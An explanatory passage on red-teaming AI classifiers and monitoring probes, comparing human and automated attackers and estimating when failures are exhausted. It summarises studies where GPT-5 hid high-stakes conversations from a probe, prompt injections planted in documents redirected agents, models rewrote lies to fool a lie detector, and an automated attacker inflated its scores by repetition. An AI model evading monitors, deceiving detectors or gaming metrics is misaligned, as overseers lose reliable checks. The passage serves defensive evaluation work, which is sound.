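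Some attackers and judges also received a description of the kinds of conversation in the final test. For a probe that detects whether an assistant followed instructions, ten iterations with this description raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.87. Without it, the AUC reached only 0.79. A probe for harmful replies hardly improved either way.

None of these probes beat the best one trained on ordinary generated conversations. Asking a model to write examples of each listed kind worked at least as well as attacking the probe. The experiment included no attackers working without the record, so the record's contribution is unknown.

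### What coverage means for the search

Checkervarty's main experiments used the ordinary generated conversations, not the attacks. They measured the median number of examples a probe needs to get half of its possible improvement on one kind of conversation.

| What the probe detects | Examples needed, all of the tested kind | Examples needed, mixed kinds | Share of the gain left without the tested kind |
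|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Following instructions | 11 | 117 | 67% |

Each kind of failure was about equally easy to learn from its own examples. The instruction probe needed far more mixed data because examples of one kind helped it little with the others. For instance, learning to recognize an unjustified refusal may not help it detect an answer to the wrong question. The ordering was the same on real conversations.

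If the same holds for attacks, developers should care less about how hard a failure was to find than about whether it belongs to a kind they already have. Checkervarty offers a rough test. Train on one kind, measure the AUC on the other kinds, and call it T. With K kinds in total, the number of mixed examples that do the work of one example of the right kind is approximately

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

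Suppose attackers have found five kinds of failure. If T is 0.95, the formula gives 1.4, so the kinds largely cover one another and more examples of any kind will be enough. If T is 0.6, it gives 4.2, and each kind needs its own examples. On real conversations, the estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 kinds, but nobody has checked it on human attacks.

Human attackers could use the same record, though no study has tested this. It would show them where to stop, unlike the list of known weaknesses given to the hate speech attackers. It could also have discouraged the injury contractors from writing so many variations on one tactic.

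However, attackers shouldn't trust every entry. In Blandfort and Graham's study, GPT-5 got past the probe in 49% of its attempts to hide a high-stakes conversation, while GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 4%. A record based on GPT-OSS-120B's attempts might therefore list as "handled" many conversations that GPT-5 could hide from the probe. Each entry should include who tried and for how long. The list of unexplored regions is also limited to what the judge model can think of, so people should be free to add to it.

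### People and programs against the same targets

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) provides one of the most direct comparisons of human and automated attackers. The targets were AI agents that read documents while working for a user, and attackers planted text to make the agent do something the user hadn't asked for. People competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. An automated search attempted 29 of the same challenges, with up to 800 queries per challenge. The test environment automatically checked whether an attack had worked, and human judges ruled on appeals.

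At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69%. But up to about 500 people tried each scenario, and the search ran only once. If a single run has a 30% chance of success, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Comparing the search with individuals is fairer, and by that measure it was already competitive. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

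*The Attacker Moves Second* also reports that the search seemed to use only strategies already known from the literature or the internet. This suggests people may still be needed to devise new kinds of attack, but the observation is based on a quick look at the results.

People had a clearer advantage in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, where people and language models rewrote true and deceptive statements to mislead a lie-detection classifier. The classifier's AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.59 after people's attacks and 0.77 after language models' attacks. People averaged 4.5 attempts to reach their largest effect, compared with 3.0 for language models.

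The models usually made lies look true but rarely made truthful statements look deceptive. After their attacks, the classifier recognized only 9% of the deceptive statements but 96% of the truthful ones. With equal numbers of each, it would be right about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Its AUC was still well above chance, however, so the models had mostly made everything look more truthful, and a different threshold would recover part of the lost accuracy. Human attackers had disrupted the classifier's ranking of the statements, which changing the threshold can't fix.

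Programs look much better on speed. In *AIRTBench* (2025), which used a set of AI security challenges, people took an average of 41.6 hours to solve one of the easier challenges, while several language models took about a minute. The human figures probably measure elapsed time rather than working time, since some averages exceed 2,000 hours. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attempts succeeded more often than manual ones on most challenges, especially those that rewarded systematic exploration. Manual attempts sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning. People who automate may also be more skilled, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation.

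### Dividing the work

Generated attacks can make time per failure misleadingly low. Suppose the second version of Sinha and colleagues' generator writes 10,000 sentences and a person spends 30 seconds checking each. At the measured rates, 78% will have the right label and 88% of those will fool the classifier. That is about 6,900 verified failures in 83 hours, or 44 seconds each. Crowdworkers in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI needed about 11 minutes per failure, by the earlier estimate. But most of the generated failures recombine old ones, so the developer collects examples faster but doesn't learn much about new weaknesses.

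It makes sense for programs to do the repetitive searching while people look for the first examples of a new kind of failure. Subject experts can also direct the programs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that expert-guided search produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on the two susceptible models, although the experts mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively.

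People also have to check what the program counts as success. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated attacker earned high scores by repeating a string until the model was likely to echo it, so its scores were a poor measure of the defense. People could catch many such errors without reading everything by checking a random sample of successes and every example of a supposedly new kind.

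Finally, the developer needs some attackers who have seen neither the generated attacks nor the record. If they quickly find a kind of failure that the record lists as covered, the classifier has probably learned to handle little more than the program's version of it.

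## Why failures become rarer, and which remedy fits which cause

A developer whose attackers are finding fewer failures can hire different people, build a tool, pay more or stop looking. The right choice depends on why failures have become rare. The time per failure can rise because the classifier has improved or because the attackers are bored, so the developer can't identify the cause from that measure alone.

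### How much slower the search became

The last column of this table shows how many times more effort a failure took after hardening. Where researchers reported success rates, this number is the rate before hardening divided by the rate after.

| Task | Attackers | Aids | Before hardening | After hardening | Increase in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive messages | Crowdworkers | None | 74.3% succeed | 18.3% succeed | 4.1 times |
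| Hateful messages | 20 trained annotators | List of weaknesses, then real examples | 54.7% succeed | 27.7% succeed | 2.0 times |
| Sentence inference | Crowdworkers | None | 199 s | 355 s | 1.8 times |
| Injuries in stories | Contractors | None | 20 min | 44 min | 2.2 times |
| Injuries in stories | Contractors | Highlighting and suggested words | 13 min | 26 min | 2.0 times |
| Conflicting instructions | Paid remote workers | None | 91 attempts | 448 attempts | 4.9 times |
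| Questions about images | Crowdworkers | None | 226 s | Not tested | Unknown |

Ziegler and colleagues say that people could easily find failures on earlier tasks, but that on their injury task, unaided people began to struggle after the first round of adversarial training. They are right that the injury task was harder. A crowdworker needed about three minutes to fool the first inference model, and a contractor needed 20 minutes to fool the original injury classifier.

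The search for failures slowed down in every project that measured it, and the slowdown on the injury task was not unusually large. Its factor of 2.2 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.5, which includes the factor of 1.8 for sentence inference. The largest slowdowns were for offensive messages and for the conflicting instructions given to GPT-5-Mini, whose developers trained it on attacks written by another model.

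The two times also measure different things. Counting unsuccessful attempts, Nie and colleagues' crowdworkers needed roughly 5 minutes per failure before hardening and 11 or 12 after, about 2.2 times as long, which is the same ratio as for the injury classifier. Part of that increase came from switching to a stronger type of model. The injury contractors also had to push the classifier's score below about 0.002, while the crowdworkers only needed the inference model to output a wrong label.

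The starting level still matters for the budget. At the corrected times, 5,000 failures in the inference model would take about 440 hours before hardening and 960 after. For 5,000 injuries, it would take about 1,700 hours before and 3,700 after. Both totals roughly double, but a developer may have the budget for only one of them.

### Five kinds of failure

Finding failures can take many more attempts once training has fixed the most common kinds. Suppose a classifier has five kinds of failure, and an attempt has a 10%, 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5% chance of triggering each one. The total chance is 18.5%, so an attacker needs about 5.4 attempts per failure (1 ÷ 0.185). If training completely fixes the two most common kinds, only 3.5% of attempts succeed and a failure takes about 29 attempts. Fixing the third as well raises this to about 67.

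The attackers' skill and motivation stay constant in this model, but the training examples they produce are very uneven. Of the first 100 failures, about 54 will be of the most common kind and only 3 of the rarest, so the classifier is trained on many examples of what attackers find easily and hardly any of the rest.

Now suppose each attempt takes a minute, and the developer can choose between two tools. One halves the time per attempt. The other does not change the speed but makes attackers ten times as likely to hit the two rarest kinds, for example by suggesting topics they would not have considered.

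| Kinds already fixed | Minutes per failure, no tool | With the faster tool | With the tool for rare kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 12 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| 10% and 5% | 29 | 14 | 5.9 |
| 10%, 5% and 2% | 67 | 33 | 6.7 |

On the original classifier, the tool that halves search time looks slightly better than the other. After training has fixed three kinds of failure, it still halves the time, but the other tool cuts it to a tenth. A developer who tests tools on an unhardened classifier, as most published studies did, could therefore pick the wrong one.

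The injury tool is one of the few that researchers tested on both versions. Hardening increased its advantage by a factor of only about 1.1, and probably no more than 1.7. In the invented example, the advantage of the tool for rare kinds grows by a factor of 2.8 once training has fixed two kinds. The injury tool seems to have behaved more like the faster tool, which makes sense because it helps a person finish an attack they have already thought of.

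### What software testing predicts

Software testers have long had the same trouble. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, set out to explain why large programs become reliable so slowly. If a random test triggers a bug with probability E, the chance that the bug is still undiscovered after t tests is e^(−Et), which soon becomes tiny. But the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems showed that the failure rate of a large program falls much more slowly:

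failure rate after t tests ≈ k/t

Here k is a constant. Each halving of the failure rate takes as many new tests as have already been run.

A large program contains bugs of very different frequencies. After 1,000 tests, testers have probably found any bug that one test in 50 would trigger. A bug that one test in a million would trigger is probably still there but adds almost nothing to the failure rate. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs that about one test in 1,000 would trigger, and as testing continues, they come from increasingly rare bugs. If each test has probability E of triggering a bug, that bug adds an average of E·e^(−Et) to the failure rate after t tests, which is at most about 0.37/t for any value of E.

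People attacking a classifier can find failures much more often than this formula predicts. In the study by Nie and colleagues, attackers had submitted about 19,000 sentences before the second-round inference models were trained, and about 66,000 before the third-round ones. If the verified error rate had followed k/t, it would have dropped from 8.07% to about 2.3%, but on Wikipedia passages it dropped only to 6.92%. Higher pay in the third round may have hidden some of the models' improvement, but probably not enough to explain a threefold difference.

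The formula assumes that the tests keep the same statistics throughout, but human attackers adapt. They see the model's answer, drop what no longer works and concentrate on what does, so they hit the remaining weaknesses more often than a random tester would. Each round of inference attacks also used new passages, which gave attackers new facts to work with.

A programmer can usually correct a faulty line without changing how the rest of the program behaves, but retraining a classifier can change how it classifies any input, including inputs that resemble no training example. Retraining can therefore fix many failures at once, as the first retraining on emoji did. It can also create new ones, such as the sentiment model's overcorrection on statements about immigration.

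Brady and colleagues point out that software developers can rerun automated tests to catch new bugs in parts they have already tested. Classifier developers can also retest inputs that caused old failures, but a new failure may lie somewhere nobody has looked. The number of failures an attacker could find can therefore rise after a round of training, which never happens in the five-kind model.

### Why a new tester soon finds something

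An observation about debugging by Brady and colleagues seems to apply well to testing classifiers. A debugging team usually makes rapid progress and then reaches diminishing returns, but another tester who is given the program often finds important bugs quite quickly.

They explain that testing removes only the bugs that the tests would trigger. If a team runs 1,000 tests on a tenth of a program, that tenth becomes as reliable as if the team had run 10,000 tests across the whole program. The team then sees very few failures and may conclude that the program is nearly finished, even though the other nine tenths have not improved.

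The injury contractors may have been in this position, since they worked near the border of the definition and Thomas soon found a blatant failure with the same tool. The contractors' rising time per failure was poor evidence that few failures involving plain injuries were left.

Brady and colleagues recommend that testers work in parallel instead of one after another, because each then finds bugs more often. This suits attackers with different ideas, who can all work on the same version and give the developer more failures per hour with little duplication. Retraining after every small batch, as dmz advises, makes failures rarer for everyone who comes later, but it suits attackers who all use the same trick. They would mostly produce copies if they worked in parallel, and early retraining forces them to think of something else.

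### How likely the next failure is to be new

Developers can estimate whether attackers are still finding new kinds of failure without knowing how many kinds exist. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed methods from ecology, where researchers who have caught some of the insects in a forest want to know how many species they have missed. One of these is the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all failures found

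Suppose attackers have found 60 verified failures of 11 kinds. Four common kinds account for 51 of the failures, two kinds have appeared twice each, and five have appeared once each. The estimated chance that the next failure will be a new kind is 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. If each failure takes 44 minutes to find, the attackers will need about nine hours on average to find a new kind.

This works because, if the 60 failures were put in random order, the last one would be of a kind not seen among the other 59 only if it were one of the five whose kind occurs only once. The chance of that is 5 in 60, and the next real failure should be of a new kind about as often.

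A related formula estimates how many kinds are still missing, where n is the number of failures, f₁ the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice:

missing kinds ≈ ((n − 1) ÷ n) × f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

In the example, this gives about six undiscovered kinds, so the attackers may have found only 11 of 17, even though 92% of the next failures they find are likely to be of a kind they already know.

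The time since someone last found something new is a very erratic guide to how long the next discovery will take. Böhme ran a program that searches for bugs by generating inputs automatically, and counted the different paths these inputs took through an image library. After 12 hours, the program had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, it had found one only 31 seconds earlier, which might have persuaded someone to continue. But the number of paths seen only once had fallen from 447 to 95 while the number of inputs had doubled, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about a ninth of what it had been at 12 hours. The expected wait for the next new path had risen from a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

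Böhme's program had generated more than 60 million inputs by the first of these readings. With 60 failures, the estimate is rough. Treating the five single finds as a random count gives a range of about 3% to 19%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a guarantee that holds however common each kind is, but with 60 failures its margin would be 67 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. Even with 10,000 failures, the margin is 5 points.

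The estimate can also be misleading when there are plenty of failures. If an attacker submits 60 more copies of one sentence, the estimate falls from 8% to 4%, although the copies reveal nothing new. The error is worse if an attacker follows each new idea with three variations. No kind of failure then occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero even if new kinds arrive every day. Counting each kind at most once per attacker reduces both errors.

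The result also depends on how finely someone sorts the failures. If "insults that use irony" is one kind, it may have 20 examples, but if each target of the irony makes a separate kind, most of those 20 will count as new kinds. The sorting rule should therefore be set before anyone calculates the estimate and stay the same between rounds.

Above all, the estimate covers only what the same attackers would find next in the same classifier. Böhme notes a similar limit: his program's results cover only the inputs it can generate. Even within that limit, a search that learns from its discoveries can suddenly speed up. Ten minutes into one run, the inputs had exercised 70.5% of the library's code, and his method predicted that this would rise to 71.7% in the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3%. A human attacker who thinks of a new tactic could cause the same kind of jump.

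Another approach extrapolates from how dangerous each input is, without sorting failures into kinds. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict how likely a model would be to misbehave on the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The better of its two methods came within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer about a serious problem. But the small and large sets came from the same pool of generated queries, so a person who deliberately searches outside that pool could find queries much more likely to cause misbehavior than the forecast predicts.

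### When the attackers leave

Reports can decline for reasons other than failures becoming harder to find. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bug bounty programs on HackerOne. Most received a burst of reports in their first weeks. Weekly discoveries then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the program's age, so a program ten times as old received about 40% as many.

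The bugs had probably become rarer, but people had also gone elsewhere. In months when more new programs started, existing programs received fewer reports, roughly one or two fewer for each new program. Maillart and colleagues had no record of the hours people worked, so they could not calculate time per failure or separate the two effects.

People had a financial reason to move from one program to another. Within one program, a person's total reward grew with the number of bugs they found, but the chance of finding that many fell faster. By the paper's measure, the expected payoff at a person's tenth bug was about a third of that at the first. Across all programs combined, the expected payoff kept rising slowly. A skilled person who had used their best ideas on one company's software could earn more by trying them on another's.

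Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to spend their effort on recruiting people who are new to a program instead of on keeping those who have done well. They found that a program with twice as many participants had slightly more than twice as many discoveries. This doesn't prove that doubling the number of participants would double the discoveries, because programs with many bugs or generous rewards also attract more people. But it agrees with what Brady and colleagues say about new testers, and each person's finds within a program were limited. (How limited is unclear, since the paper puts the maximum at about 40 bugs in one place and 400 in another.)

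They also suggest publicizing major updates and temporarily raising rewards when these come out. For a classifier, this would mean inviting former attackers back when it starts accepting a new kind of input, such as images or whole conversations. Ordinary retraining gives them less reason to return, because most of the old tricks will work less well than before.

### Telling the causes apart

The causes can occur together, but each leaves different traces in the data.

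| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have used up the common kinds | Time per failure rises only against the new version, and many failures are of kinds seen once | People, tools or types of input that reach rare kinds |
| Attackers repeat themselves | Many near-copies, while newcomers soon find other kinds | Earlier retraining, assigned topics, lower pay for further copies |
| The classifier recognizes their style | It also rejects their harmless texts, and does worse on texts by strangers | Harmless training texts in the same style, more writers |
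| Only disputed cases are left | Checkers confirm fewer claims and disagree more often | A narrower definition, pay for severity, or an end to the search |
| Attackers have lost interest | Fewer attempts per hour, and slower finds against the old version too | Pay for time as well as success, a bounty that rises until someone claims it |

The most useful check is to sometimes give attackers the old classifier without telling them. If they still find its failures as quickly as before, the new version is harder to fool. If they have slowed down on both, something about the attackers has changed. Kaur (2026) makes the general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a failed attack is informative only if it would have been more likely to succeed against a less safe model.

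This check takes fairly little time. Out of 400 hours of attacks, a developer could reserve 40 for the old version. At 20 minutes per failure, attackers would find about 120 failures, enough to measure their speed to within about 20%. These failures would be less useful for training, but the developer would know whether the results from the other 360 hours reflected how hard the classifier was to break or the attackers' mood.

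**Used-up kinds of failure.** If the old version is still easy to break, a high Good-Turing estimate means that failures are rare but varied. There are probably many more kinds to find, and a tool that reaches them could be worthwhile. A low estimate means that these attackers have little left to discover, so the developer should bring in a few people who have not seen the earlier attacks. If they also find nothing new, it may be time to stop.

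**Repetition.** If newcomers quickly find new kinds of failure, the earlier attackers had probably fallen into a routine. One way to prevent this is to assign topics. Dinan and colleagues did so for half of their single-message attacks, using a list of 1,365 topics that included commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. They didn't test whether this made the attacks more varied, but a random topic, unlike a list of known weaknesses, doesn't steer attackers towards particular tricks.

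**Style.** Nie and colleagues kept some writers' sentences out of the training data, which makes it possible to estimate how much their model had learned about particular people. After training on the other attackers' sentences, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 53.7% on the complete test set and from 33.7% to 49.7% on sentences by the excluded writers. The gain was 21 points overall but only 16 for writers the model had never seen, so about a quarter of the improvement seems to have depended on familiarity with the writers, while the rest carried over to new ones. The writers may have had favorite tactics as well as a recognizable style, and the comparison can't separate these.

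Hiring more writers should reduce this problem. Including harmless texts by the same people also helps, so that their style stops being a clue.

The 20-round inference experiment suggests that the failures people find in a hardened classifier need not all be disputed cases. Wallace and colleagues discarded 30% of the sentences that people wrote without a model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the updated one, mostly because the checkers disagreed. Trying to fool a model therefore accounted for five points of the increase, and updating the model for the other two. If disagreement rises much faster than this, the task definition or the rewards are more likely to be at fault. If people still find undisputed failures almost as quickly as before, the classifier has improved less than it seemed.

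Low motivation is easiest to see as a drop in the number of attempts, but attempts rose among the workers who attacked GPT-5-Mini. Ziegler and colleagues didn't report how many attempts their contractors made per hour, so it's unclear whether the frustration of working without the tool also made them try less hard.

Paying more is the natural remedy. Maillart and colleagues describe an auction, proposed by Ozment, in which the reward for a bug starts low and rises steadily until someone reports one. Only the first person to report a bug gets paid, so waiting for a higher reward risks losing it to someone else. As with a shared pool, the reward grows as failures become harder to find. But someone who has found a serious failure may keep it secret for a while, which is a serious problem if the classifier is already in use, though it matters little during development.

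If records were kept, a developer can check them for near-copies, disagreement and falling effort. Hiring newcomers and attacking the old version cost extra, so it makes sense to check the records first. Raising the bounty before checking them could mean paying for more copies of the same sentence.
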